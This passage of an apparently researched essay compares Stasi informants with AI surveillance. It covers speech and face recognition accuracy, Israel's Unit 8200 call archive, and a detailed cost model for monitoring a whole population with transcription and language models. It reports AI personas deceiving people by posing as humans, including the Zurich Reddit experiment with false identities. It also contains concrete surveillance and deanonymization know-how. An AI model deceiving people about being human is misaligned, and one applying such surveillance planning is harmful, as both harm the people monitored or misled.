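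No government publishes error rates for such reports. The nearest public evidence comes from a different task, answering questions about the news. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from popular AI assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Models have improved since, but news articles are clean text written for strangers, while people on the phone leave out whatever the other person already knows. A person or program listening in would find "Bring the thing on Thursday" hard to interpret.

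### Faces, bodies and scenes

Video programs are extremely good at one task, matching a clear photograph of a face to another photograph of the same person. In 2014, the best program that developers submitted to the US standards agency, NIST, for testing failed to find the right person in about 4 percent of searches. By 2018, the best program failed in 0.2 percent of searches of a database of 12 million people, more than any human officer could search. In 2025, a program from the Japanese company NEC failed in 0.07 percent of searches in NIST's test with the same number of people.

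Those tests mostly use portraits, such as police mugshots. Street cameras film faces from above, in bad light and in motion. When NIST tested programs in 2017 on video of people who weren't cooperating, success rates ranged from about 60 to over 99 percent, depending on the footage and the program. Programs have improved since then, but a blurred image of a face still contains less information than a sharp one. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the London police's live system in 2023 by having volunteers walk past the cameras among ordinary pedestrians. At the usual setting, the system recognized 89 percent of the volunteers on its watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the list, it raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000, which would still produce many false alerts in a large city.

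Every such system has a threshold, a level of similarity above which it reports a match. A police force that lowers the threshold misses fewer wanted people but stops more innocent ones. NIST found in 2019 that many programs wrongly matched faces from some ethnic groups 10 to 100 times as often as faces from others.

Following someone from one camera to the next is harder when the face is too small to recognize. Programs then compare build, gait and, above all, clothes. This works well within a single afternoon. On a standard set of test images, the top match from a program described by Xinqian Gu and colleagues in 2022 was the right person every time when the clothes were the same, but only 55 percent of the time when they were different. Later programs do better, but a face, a phone or a number plate is much more useful for tracking someone over weeks.

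The newest tools are models that describe a scene in words. An officer can type "man in a green jacket getting into a white van" to search a week of footage that someone once had to watch. But adding video to audio doesn't always help. When Ge's team gave the same models both, the video improved the transcript from Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash but made its timing of the speech less accurate.

### Reading intentions from faces

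A picture can show that someone is wearing a green jacket, but calling that person "nervous" or "about to cause trouble" is an interpretation. Companies sell software that they claim can read such states from faces, but the science behind it is weak. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed about a thousand studies of facial expression. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only around 30 percent of the time, and that they also scowl when concentrating or when they have a stomach ache. A program could therefore detect scowls almost perfectly and still be wrong about whether a person is angry.

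Programs can predict other hidden traits better than chance, but not accurately enough to judge one person. Michal Kosinski reported in 2021 that a program shown the faces of a liberal and a conservative correctly identified them 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Some of the program's accuracy came from age, sex and ethnicity. People had also chosen the photographs for dating sites and Facebook, where a pose or a beard is partly a way of expressing political views.

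The evidence for lie detection is even weaker. The EU-funded project iBorderCtrl built an automated border interview that looked for deception in travelers' faces. In an early test on 32 people, the method was right about three-quarters of the time. The participants had been told whether to lie or tell the truth, so even this modest accuracy may not hold for a frightened traveler who is telling the truth.

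What people write or say about their plans is better evidence of intent than their faces, which is one reason the speech programs matter more to a secret police than the emotion detectors. But words also mislead, because people boast, joke and complain without meaning to act.

### One file per person

The state can link these fragments into a file on a person, mostly without a language model. A shared phone number can connect call records, a bank account and a delivery order. A camera reads a number plate, and the vehicle register gives the owner's name. Many countries require an identity card to buy a SIM card, which lets the state trace a phone directly to a citizen. Analysts have less work to do when more records carry the same number.

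Records without names can often still be linked to a person because people's movements are distinctive. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone location data for 1.5 million people. Four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. An agency that knows where someone was on four occasions, for example from card payments, can usually find that person in an anonymous set of phone records.

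Language models can connect people through what they write, which databases could not do. Robin Staab and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), gave models the comments of 520 users of the discussion site Reddit and asked for traits such as age, income and place of residence. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, got about 85 percent right on its first guess, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The users hadn't stated these traits outright, but a model could infer where someone lived from, for example, a local term for a kind of junction on their way to work. The researchers had no official records to check against, so they counted an answer as right if it matched the judgment of human readers who had studied the same comments and could also look things up.

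Matching anonymous accounts to real people has since also become practical. Simon Lermen and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), took users of the technology forum Hacker News, removed direct clues to their identity, and had language models search for the same people on the professional network LinkedIn. The models found up to 68 percent of them, with nine out of ten proposed matches correct. Older methods found almost none. The test favored the models because the researchers needed to confirm each identity, so they chose users who had once linked the two accounts themselves. People who have tried hard to stay anonymous would presumably be harder to identify. Still, this work used to take a person hours per account, and hardly any state could have afforded it for everyone who posts a complaint.

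A linked file also spreads errors. If a daughter uses her father's phone, her calls go into his file, even if every word is transcribed correctly.

### Unit 8200

Israel has made the best-documented attempt to run the whole chain on a population. The evidence comes mainly from anonymous intelligence officers and leaked company documents, and the army disputes parts of it.

*Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with Local Call and the Guardian, traces the project to a wave of stabbings in 2015. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer responsible for the West Bank, concluded that watching suspects was not enough. An officer who served under him described the new approach as "tracking everyone, all the time." One early product, called "noisy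 message", collected Palestinians' text messages and rated how dangerous each one seemed.

The first obstacle was storage, because Unit 8200's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. Sariel, who took over the unit in 2021, met Microsoft's chief executive that year. From 2022, Microsoft engineers helped build a separate area for the unit on the company's cloud platform, which let it store the calls of millions of people. Several sources said the goal was to store a million calls an hour. Around the clock, that would be more than four calls a day for every inhabitant of the West Bank and Gaza, including children, so the unit evidently meant to keep nearly every call.

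By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, and some of it may not have been audio. If all of it was, listening to it once would have taken about 104,000 people a year, which is more than the Stasi's full-time staff in 1989. An archive that large makes sense only if its owner expects machines to do most of the listening.

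+972 Magazine reported in March 2025 that the unit was already using small language models to transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it. Two sources said the models picked out people who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that flagged words suggesting "troublemaking", and said the army had used such models to predict who might throw stones during a raid. The sources gave no figures for how often those predictions were correct.

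The large model was meant to go further and answer questions about individuals. Its project leader, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, said in a public lecture in 2024 that existing models could handle only standard Arabic, not the dialects. OpenAI had also refused to let the unit install its model on a closed internal system. So the unit trained its own on about 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted conversations. Reservists who worked at technology companies helped after October 2023. Everyday calls by people suspected of nothing were useful for training this tool for finding suspects, because they taught the model how people speak. One source gave the example of a person phoning to say that they were waiting outside the school, which has no intelligence value. The training was still going on in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the army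 had started using the model.

Three sources told +972 that the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. In the West Bank it often provided grounds for arrest. Some officers said that it had saved Israeli lives by catching people who announced on the phone that they wanted to become martyrs. Another officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone and had no good reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse." Sources also said that it had been used to blackmail people and to justify killings after the fact.

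*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), quotes an intelligence officer who had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew. A fuller version, the Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, adds that the same officer saw the system treat a list of high school students as potential militants because the wrong document had been linked to people's files. The chain also fed Lavender, a program that scored people from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using data such as intercepted calls and family ties. +972 reports that Lavender had a known error rate of 10 percent and that human approval of its targets amounted to a "rubber stamp".

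The army told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. In the West Bank, though, commanders who knew no Arabic could read Hebrew machine translations of intercepted material and pick people to arrest without going through the unit's language centers. Both accounts can be true if the army checks translations before airstrikes but not before arrests. Either way, the machine translations removed a step that had depended on a limited number of linguists.

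Intelligence sources told +972 that the most pressing issue in the West Bank was the number of arrests the models made possible, rather than their accuracy. Israel can hold Palestinians without charge for renewable six-month terms, on secret evidence, and a vague suspicion is often enough. One source mentioned a division commander who wanted a hundred arrests a month. A transcript with every fourth word wrong may be good enough for that purpose. High error rates restrain a government only if it has to convince someone, such as a judge, or if it cares about arresting the right person.

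The unit also failed to warn Israel before Hamas attacked from Gaza on October 7, 2023, even though Gaza was one of the most heavily monitored places in the world. Part of the reason is that the cloud archive then mainly covered the West Bank. But the New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year before the attack, and that officials had dismissed it as beyond the group's abilities. After the attack, the unit became more enthusiastic about storing Gaza's calls.

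Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians through its services, and the army denied working with the company to store or process data. Microsoft later withdrew some of the services, though Amnesty International notes that the company still supplies other products to Israel's defense ministry.

### Other agencies

Far less is known about other countries, and most of it concerns money and equipment. Privacy International found that Britain had set aside £330 million over four years for a fund that invests in national security technology, and that British agencies had contracted with Amazon to host their data. The United States has paid for more chips and data centers for its spy agencies. The magazine +972 reported that the CIA has a chatbot for analyzing public sources. Former American and British officials told the magazine that Israel was taking greater risks with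 AI in intelligence analysis than their own services were. These officials have an interest in saying so, but their services also operate under laws that restrict what they can do with their own citizens' calls.

Some of this work is neither secret nor done by spies. In early 2025 the US government reportedly began using AI to review foreign students' social media accounts so that it could revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The students had posted the material themselves, so the government needed no wiretaps, but it did need a program, or a great many clerks, to judge whether a post expressed support for an armed group or sympathy for the people of Gaza.

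Most governments that buy monitoring tools don't build their own models. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, from October 2026, covers social media monitoring, face recognition, phone extraction, mass interception and spyware, and finds that both democracies and dictatorships use them. Most of these tools collect material, and governments usually keep secret how much of it people or machines then analyze.

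### Talk that never enters the chain

AI can analyze only what has been recorded in a readable form. When an app encrypts messages from one phone to the other, a state that taps the cable between them gets scrambled data. It may still learn who contacted whom and when, which is useful for linking, but a language model can't analyze what the messages say. Governments get around this by using spyware or seizing phones, but both methods work on particular devices, so someone must first decide whose devices to target.

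Much conversation happens in kitchens, on walks and after church, and never passes through a device. Phones have put a microphone near most of these conversations, but that doesn't mean they are recorded, and constant recording by millions of phones would be hard to hide.

Some of what a secret police most wants to know has not yet been said or written. Sariel argued that everyone should be watched because the young men who attacked with kitchen knives had given no sign beforehand. In his 2021 book, he wrote that such an attacker sometimes doesn't know even a day earlier that he will attack.

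## What informants did and what could replace them

To find out what people said in kitchens and on walks, the Stasi needed someone present whom the speaker trusted. An informant could also ask questions and judge whether a colleague who threatened to leave the country meant it. A few informants influenced the groups they belonged to. Because anyone might be an informant, even people who had never met one watched what they said.

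Most of the work was dull. In Münkel, Florath counts just over 90,000 informants whose job was to watch their own workplace or area of responsibility. The work of the 4,000 who infiltrated opposition groups is much harder to replace with software.

### How the Stasi recruited

An officer began by secretly investigating the candidate's personality, interests and friends. This usually took a year or more, according to Müller-Enbergs (2023), in *Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work*. The Stasi's internal dictionary, MfS (1985), describes recruitment as deliberately influencing the candidate to create the necessary motives. The officer normally held several conversations and set a few small tasks before asking the candidate to inform. Officers could also recruit someone on the spot, for instance when they held compromising material on that person. According to the dictionary, such material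 was supposed to make the candidate want to make amends.

A new informant wrote out a pledge by hand, chose a cover name, and then met the officer regularly, usually in a borrowed flat. The officer used these meetings to talk the informant out of any scruples, and left the informant unsure what would happen if the meetings stopped.

Officers often skipped steps when recruiting informants. In 1973 researchers at the Stasi's own college reviewed recruitment files, and Müller-Enbergs reports that they found a proper judgment of the candidate's honesty and reliability in only 15 percent of cases. Four-fifths of the assessments listed objective facts but left out the candidate's personality.

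### Why people agreed

In 1967 a Stasi officer, Manfred Hempel, surveyed informants in the Potsdam district for his dissertation. He asked why they had first agreed to inform and why they still did, and each could give more than one main reason.

| Main reason given | When recruited (%) | At the time of the survey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It was socially necessary | 60.5 | 78.0 |
| Moral duty or conscience | 49.1 | 70.4 |
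| Personal gain | 27.4 | 21.6 |
| Threats or blackmail | 23.4 | 12.6 |
| Self-satisfaction | 11.9 | 25.4 |

These answers probably overstate how many informants acted out of conviction. The informants were answering the Stasi, and anyone who had quit in disgust was no longer there to ask. Nearly half remembered fear, stress or inhibition when the Stasi approached them, and a person who had been afraid to refuse might prefer to say they acted out of duty. Still, historians of the Stasi also think that ideals were the most common motive and blackmail the least common. Officers used blackmail less after the 1960s because they had learned that people who reported under duress were unreliable.

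Prisoners, who had less freedom to refuse, gave other reasons. Müller-Enbergs cites a 1987 Stasi report on 166 informants recruited in Stasi jails. Fifty-five percent of them wanted to make amends, 40 percent hoped for advantages such as early release, and 5 percent hoped to be allowed to leave for West Germany.

The Stasi preferred to recruit people who believed in the regime, and about half of its informants belonged to the ruling party. People who disliked the party were careful around its members, so the candidates most willing to report tended to hear less.

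### Refusals, departures and officers' time

Informants stayed for six to ten years on average. To keep about 109,000 of them, the Stasi would have had to recruit 11,000 to 18,000 every year.

Figures on refusal exist only for particular groups. Among informants in the Stasi's jails, 11 percent refused to continue, because fellow prisoners punished informants severely. Most conscripts who informed stopped when their military service ended, partly because they no longer wanted to do it. Florath writes that many informants quit in the 1980s, often by telling a friend or a pastor, since an informant whose secret was out was of no use. The Stasi usually just closed the file, but it persecuted some of those who quit and was even prepared to ruin their reputations by spreading the word that they had been informants.

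A dissertation by three Stasi officers, Amm, Graessler and Schwarz (1972), gives an idea of how much time running informants took. It concerns lead informants, who ran other informants on an officer's behalf. Directing one full-time lead informant apparently took an officer about 40 hours a month, including travel. Together the two spent about 160 hours a month working with informants. Amm and colleagues complained that some full-time lead informants ran only 10 to 15 people, which would come to between 11 and 16 hours a month per person. Even at eight hours a month each, running 109,000 active informants would have taken the equivalent of about 5,500 full-time staff.

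The dissertation recommended lead informants partly because officers would have fewer evening meetings and a more harmonious family life. The lead informants were less happy, and Amm and colleagues found that about 70 percent of them blamed problems such as poor discipline about meetings on their informants' weak commitment to the Stasi.

### Zersetzung

In the 1970s East Germany wanted international recognition, and political trials looked bad abroad. The Stasi turned increasingly to a method it called *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", which meant covertly wrecking opponents' lives and splitting their groups. A January 1976 directive listed proven techniques, including damaging someone's reputation with a mixture of true and false information, arranging failures at work, and making the members of a group suspect each other. Officers also forged letters and moved things around in people's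 flats. The historian Mike Dennis estimates that the Stasi opened 4,500 to 5,000 "operational cases" against opponents each year in the late 1980s, though some may not have involved *Zersetzung*.

To carry out Zersetzung well, officers had to know what would hurt a particular person. A rumor of an affair does more damage in a marriage that is already in trouble, and someone close to the couple is likely to know that. The Stasi's definition of Zersetzung named informants as the principal force for carrying it out. Employers, housing offices and sometimes doctors also had to cooperate.

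Some informants were very close to their targets. Wolfgang Schnur defended dissidents in court while reporting on them, and Ibrahim Böhme helped found an opposition group. Florath names both among the informants who constantly tried to paralyze and split the opposition. In early 1990 each led a new political party until the files exposed him as an informant. Knud Wollenberger reported for years on his own wife, the peace activist Vera Wollenberger.

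This closeness worried the Stasi too. Its 1952 guidelines called for informants who could win the trust of enemy groups, but [*The Stasi Files Unveiled*](#) describes officers who became uneasy when an informant's friendship with a target seemed genuine.

### Getting access without a friend

Phones and home devices already give police access to some private conversations. Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, can switch on a phone's microphone, and researchers have documented its use against journalists and activists in many countries. In 2017 prosecutors in an Arkansas murder case obtained recordings from an Amazon smart speaker. Listening through every phone and speaker in a country is still hypothetical.

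Chatbot records are a newer source, and in one respect they resemble an informant's reports more than a wiretap does, because a chatbot asks follow-up questions and people tell it things they might otherwise tell only a friend. The philosopher Seth Lazar, interviewed in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026), thinks language models could easily become "snitches". In October 2025, US prosecutors cited a suspect's ChatGPT history when they charged him with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. OpenAI had said two months earlier that it might report users who planned to hurt others to the police. A government that searched everyone's chats for disloyalty would need the same access on a much larger scale, and would learn nothing about people who kept politics out of their chats.

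The third possibility is an AI-run persona, a fake account operated by a language model that joins online groups. Ball opens with a scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of them in American cities. The personas post for months to build a history, then join the Signal and Telegram groups where people organize protests against immigration raids, and report the meeting places and any unguarded remarks. Encryption doesn't help the protesters, because a member of a group can read its messages. Ball calls this a "near-future hypothetical", but argues that all the technology already exists and is in wide use.

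Some of the AI that could replace informants is on sale. The news site 404 Media reported in April 2025 that a company called Massive Blue was selling AI personas to American police, designed to talk to suspected traffickers and "college protesters". One Arizona county had signed a contract worth $360,000, but the personas had not led to any known arrests.

Tests show that language models can pass for people, at least briefly. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants texted for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to adopt a persona. Participants mistook the model for the human 73 percent of the time. Today's models are better, but infiltrating a protest group may mean keeping up a false identity for months among people who know each other and may ask to meet.

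### Judging what someone will do

Machines may be better than friends at some judgments of character. Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell tested this in 2015 with the Facebook "likes" of more than 86,000 people. A program's estimates of personality matched people's own questionnaire answers more closely than their friends' estimates did. Given the 1973 findings about the Stasi's files, many of its officers would have judged people less accurately than either the program or the friends.

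But a secret police mostly wants to know what someone will do. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user's conversations about gun violence. The company banned the account, but staff decided against telling the police because they saw no sign of an imminent attack. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A good informant might have asked about the user's intentions or noticed a gun in the house. An informant might also have missed the danger, so this case doesn't show that humans are better at predicting violence. It does suggest that knowing what someone has said is often not enough to predict what they will do.

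### Influencing a group from outside

To test whether AI personas can persuade strangers, a University of Zurich team secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In some, the AI claimed a false identity, such as being a rape victim. The team reported in a draft that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, and that nobody had accused the accounts of being AI. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, a strong outcry led the researchers to decide not to publish the study.

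Persuading strangers in a debating forum is much easier than gaining the influence Böhme had. The others in his group let him help decide what it would do because they had known him for years. A persona in an online group could start quarrels or push for a reckless plan, but the members would not make it treasurer without meeting it in person.

Some parts of Zersetzung never required a friend of the target, and governments already do them online. In February 2026 OpenAI described the records of a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had written about a campaign against dissidents abroad. Its methods included forged documents and a false report that one dissident had died. According to OpenAI, the campaign used thousands of fake accounts but also hundreds of human operators. The harassment in this case is documented, and AI helped with some of it. An automated campaign that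 found each target's weak points and exploited them for months is still hypothetical, though the linked files and language models it would need exist.

### Distrust

Fear of informants spread much further than the informants themselves, and it lasted. Economists who compared East German counties found that, after reunification, people in counties that had had more informants per head trusted strangers less and rated themselves as less sociable.

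Devices can also frighten people. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by 20 to 30 percent after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013. But someone who fears being monitored through a phone can leave it at home and talk to a friend, unless the friend might be an informant. AI personas would make people suspicious of strangers online, which could badly hurt a movement that recruits there, but they would not give anyone a reason to doubt a sister or an old classmate.

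### Will human informants survive?

Arash Beidollahkhani, who studies authoritarian politics, argues in Small Wars Journal's *Why Human Informants Still Matter in the Age of AI Surveillance* (2026) that AI has amplified human informing rather than replaced it. He says technology may find patterns, but people still interpret them, report suspicious behavior and enforce social norms. He points to workplace monitoring in Iran, online denunciations in wartime Russia and neighborhood committees in China. These examples show that governments still use informants, but not that they need to, since a state with an existing network may keep it out of habit or because it costs little.

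Whether software could replace informants depends on where people talk. If most private conversation passes through devices that the state can read, the state has little need for the 90,000 informants who watched their own workplaces. Office messages, door records and chat groups contain much of what those informants reported, and software can monitor them continuously. These records also contain some of the context that Beidollahkhani thinks only people can supply. For example, the state may understand a joke better from ten years of someone's messages than from a neighbor's explanation. It would still want people inside the few groups that worry it most.

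If people move sensitive conversations offline, the state again needs an informant or a bug in the room. Phone records may still show who met, or that six friends all switched off their phones on the same evening, but not what they said. Personas are no use offline. In that case, Beidollahkhani is right about access and influence, and probably about distrust.

AI could also reduce the work of using human informants, which supports his view that the two will be combined. The Stasi spent a year or more investigating each candidate, but officers with linked records might now find a candidate's debts, friendships and grievances in an afternoon. They could also use a language model to summarize the informant's reports and check them against phone records. This would save many of the hours that officers spent on each informant, though they would still have to persuade people to inform on their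 friends. No government is known to handle informants this way.

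## What it would cost to monitor a whole population

Software can replace a country's missing listeners only if the state can afford to run it on everyone. For recorded speech, that cost is easy to estimate, because AI companies publish what they charge to transcribe an hour of audio and to read a given amount of text:

Daily cost = N × h × (r + k × q)

N is the number of people, and h is the hours of speech the state records from each of them per day. Transcribing one hour costs r. The transcript of that hour contains k tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes), and the model costs q for each token it reads. The state therefore has N × h hours of speech to process each day, and each hour costs r + k × q.

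### A country of East Germany's size

Suppose a state records half an hour of speech a day from each of 16.4 million people, for a total of 8.2 million hours a day. To hear it all, roughly a million people would have to listen for eight hours a day with no days off, which is about 11 times the Stasi's full-time staff.

On its late-2026 price list, OpenAI charges $0.0045 a minute for its standard transcription model, or 27 cents an hour. Its cheapest new language model, gpt-6-luna, costs 10 cents per million input tokens. If people talk at 150 words a minute and a token is about three-quarters of an English word, an hour of speech comes to 12,000 tokens, which cost about an eighth of a cent to process.

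At those prices, monitoring the whole country costs $2.2 million a day, or about $810 million a year, which is $50 per inhabitant. A human listener would have to work for 27 cents an hour to match that price.

Open-weight models, whose files are public so that anyone can run them without the developer's consent, are much cheaper. Cloudflare's *whisper-large-v3-turbo* page lists a fast version of one such model, OpenAI's Whisper, at $0.00051 a minute, or 3 cents an hour. For reading, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the Chinese company's V4-Flash, also open-weight, at 22 cents per million tokens outside peak hours. With these two models, the bill falls to about $270,000 a day, or $100 million a year, which is $6 per inhabitant. Some of that saving comes with lower accuracy, since Whisper sometimes invents phrases.

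The estimate counts each speaker separately, so a half-hour call between two inhabitants counts as an hour. Recording both ends in one file would halve the state's bill and the number of human listeners it would need. But separate recordings make it clear who said what, and some transcription companies charge for each one. AssemblyAI does, according to its *Speech-to-text API pricing guide (2026)* (Foster, 2026).

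### Which assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which uses open-weight models for both steps. The low transcription price, 12 cents an hour, is the lowest that Foster found among nine providers. The high price, 96 cents an hour, comes from Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text pricing*. That price applies to a customer's first 500,000 minutes each month. This country would use those up in a minute and a half, so a real customer of that size would pay less.

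| Change to the first estimate | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 million | $810 million |
| Two hours of speech per person instead of half an hour | $8.9 million | $3.2 billion |
| Twice as many tokens per hour | $2.2 million | $815 million |
| OpenAI's most expensive general model, gpt-6-astra, reads everything | $3.2 million | $1.2 billion |
| Transcription at 12 cents an hour | $1.0 million | $360 million |
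| Transcription at 96 cents an hour | $7.9 million | $2.9 billion |
| Open-weight models for both steps | $0.27 million | $100 million |

Transcription makes up more than 99 percent of the cost in the first estimate, so the total hardly changes for the many languages that need more tokens than English does. Even replacing gpt-6-luna with gpt-6-astra, which costs a hundred times as much per token, raises the total by less than half.

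Some models can process audio directly, without a transcript. Google charges 30 cents per million tokens of audio for its Flash-Lite model, and half that for work that can wait. If Flash-Lite uses 25 tokens per second of audio, as Google's other audio models do, an hour costs 2.7 cents, or 1.35 cents at the lower rate. That is no more than the open-weight models cost, but it leaves officers with no text to search later.

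A state would have reason to keep the transcripts, because it could search them again whenever its leaders had a new concern. The Stasi could not do this with the tapes it erased. One day's transcripts come to 98 billion tokens, which gpt-6-luna could reread for less than $10,000. Rereading a year of transcripts to answer a new question would cost about $3.6 million, and much less if a search program first picked out the passages likely to be relevant.

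### Karl-Marx-Stadt again

The Stasi's Karl-Marx-Stadt district intercepted 444,000 calls in the first nine months of 1989 and transcribed about 2 percent of them. If the average call lasted three minutes, transcribing and reading all of them would now cost about $6,000, including $27 for the reading. The open-weight models would do it for about $740. If the calls averaged ten minutes, the totals would be $20,000 and $2,500.

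If each call lasted three minutes, the same work would have taken about 75 Stasi employees the full nine months. The $6,000 doesn't include the cost of connecting the taps.

### Cameras

Video costs far more, mainly because cameras run all day. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), China has over 600 million surveillance cameras, or roughly three for every seven people. At that ratio, a country of 16.4 million people would have about 7 million cameras.

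Google charges $0.002 a minute for live video, or $2.88 per camera per day. Watching all 7 million cameras would cost about $20 million a day, or $7.4 billion a year, some nine times the first estimate for speech. That covers only the model's input, and any descriptions it writes cost extra. The view is also rather coarse, since the price works out to 33 tokens per second of video, barely more than Google counts for a second of sound.

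Analyzing the footage later would cut the bill to $3 million a day, or $1.1 billion a year, if Flash-Lite used the same number of tokens at its lower price for slower processing. Delayed analysis could show where someone went last Tuesday, but it would be too slow to help stop them at the station. Smaller programs, often running on a chip inside the camera, recognize faces and number plates without a language model.

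### Filtering before analysis

Most footage shows an empty corridor or a parked car. A simple program can detect movement and pass on only the footage that contains it. If 5 percent of the footage remained, live analysis would cost $1 million a day instead of $20 million, though the share would be much higher for a camera on a busy street than for one in a stairwell.

Filtering calls saves substantial money only if it happens before transcription, when the state knows who is calling whom but not what they say. Transcribing a tenth of the calls, chosen by telephone number, would cut the first estimate to about $220,000 a day. The Stasi's mail inspectors similarly selected letters by their envelopes. But filtering by number misses people who have attracted no attention, and finding them was the reason for recording everyone. Removing silence before transcription loses much less information.

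It would cost about $980,000 a day to have gpt-6-astra read every transcript. If a weaker model, gpt-6-luna, read everything and passed on only the most suspicious 1 percent, the total would fall to about $20,000 a day. But gpt-6-astra would then never see a conversation that gpt-6-luna had wrongly dismissed. That 1 percent would also still amount to 82,000 hours of talk a day, so the officers' time could easily cost more than the software.

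### What the formula leaves out

The state doesn't have to buy microphones to monitor telephone calls, because people buy their own phones. World After Capital's *Informational Freedom* puts the cost of making a capable smartphone at under $100. Cameras are a bigger expense. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison’s AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* quotes Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, boasting that its police body cameras cost $70. Even at that price, 7 million cameras would cost $490 million, and a street camera also needs a pole, a power supply and someone to install it.

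Storing speech is cheap. At Villasenor's 2011 price of 17 cents per person, storing a year of everyone's calls would cost $2.8 million. The transcripts alone would fit on fewer than ten large hard disks.

Sending video over a network can cost almost as much as analyzing it. *Informational Freedom* gives a 2019 price of 10 cents per gigabyte for mobile data in the most competitive markets. At that price, a camera that sends a gigabyte an hour would cost $2.40 a day, which is a strong reason to use fixed lines or process the video in the camera. Sending a year of one person's calls would cost about 33 cents.

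The companies' prices include chips, electricity and profit, but a secret police that won't hand its recordings to a foreign company has to pay for chips and power itself. The chip company Groq lists a version of Whisper that runs 216 times faster than speech, so about 1,600 copies running day and night could keep up with the whole country. If each copy needed one AI chip, drawing 1.5 kilowatts with its cooling, they would use 2.4 megawatts. In a 2026 interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel put the base cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, apparently per year. At that rate, 2.4 megawatts would cost $24 million to $36 million a year. The estimate is rough because one chip per copy is a guess, but it suggests that Cloudflare's price for the same work, about $92 million a year, isn't artificially low.

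Cameras also break. If one in twenty failed each year, 350,000 would need repair. A technician who fixed four a day could fix about 900 a year, so the state would need about 400 technicians, roughly as many as Department 26 employed in Berlin.

### Two earlier estimates

The best-known earlier estimate covers tracking people's locations rather than listening to them. In 2014 the lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani compared what it cost American police to track one suspect by different methods. According to Gizmodo's summary, *It's Insanely Cheap for Cops to Track Your Cell Phone*, secretly following the suspect by car cost up to $275 an hour and tracking the suspect's phone cost as little as 4 cents, a nearly 7,000-fold difference.

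Bankston and Soltani wrote *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* in response to a US Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker. Five justices had written that 28 days of such tracking violated a reasonable expectation of privacy, but they gave no clear rule for other cases. The essay proposed that courts treat a new technique as a violation if it makes the same surveillance at least ten times cheaper, a rule Soltani (2014) also describes in *The Cost of Surveillance*. Automated listening would easily pass that threshold in any country where a listener earns more than $2.70 an hour.

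With open-weight models, transcribing and reading an hour of speech now costs about 3 cents, slightly less than it cost to track a phone for an hour in 2014. Schneier calls the first kind of monitoring spying and the second surveillance.

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a much more extreme system, in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" that constantly sends out encrypted audio and video for software to check for forbidden activity. He discussed it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as one possible way for humanity to survive if some future technology let almost anyone cause mass destruction. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a report on the paper that circulated on a mailing list, gives his figures as $140 per tag and less than 1 percent of world GDP to equip everyone. For 7.7 billion people, the tags would cost about $1.1 trillion, which was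 slightly over 1 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates and under 1 percent after adjusting for price differences between countries.

Tags for 16.4 million people would be a one-time cost of $2.3 billion, less than a single year of analyzing what they record. If each tag recorded 16 hours a day, transcribing the audio and analyzing the transcripts would cost $3.2 billion a year even with open-weight models, because transcription companies generally charge for silence too. Live video analysis at Google's price would add $11.5 billion a year.

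### How prices have moved

The price of reading text has fallen sharply since those estimates were made. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices have fallen roughly 600-fold since 2020. Prices for the cheapest class of models have halved about every 1.1 years, while prices for the most advanced models show almost no steady trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a similar split. The price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, but running the best current models costs 3 to 18 times more each year.

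A secret police force benefits mostly from the first trend, because last year's performance at a tenth of the price is often good enough. Detecting a conversation about a strike doesn't get harder every year unless people start talking in hints.

Prices have continued to fall in 2026. In July OpenAI cut the price of the smallest GPT-5.6 model by about 80 percent, to 20 cents per million tokens, three weeks after launching it, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). By October its successor, gpt-6-luna, cost 10 cents, a roughly tenfold fall in three months. This changes the estimate here by almost nothing, because reading was already a small part of the bill. Transcription prices have fallen less. OpenAI's current model costs a quarter less per minute than its older gpt-4o-transcribe.

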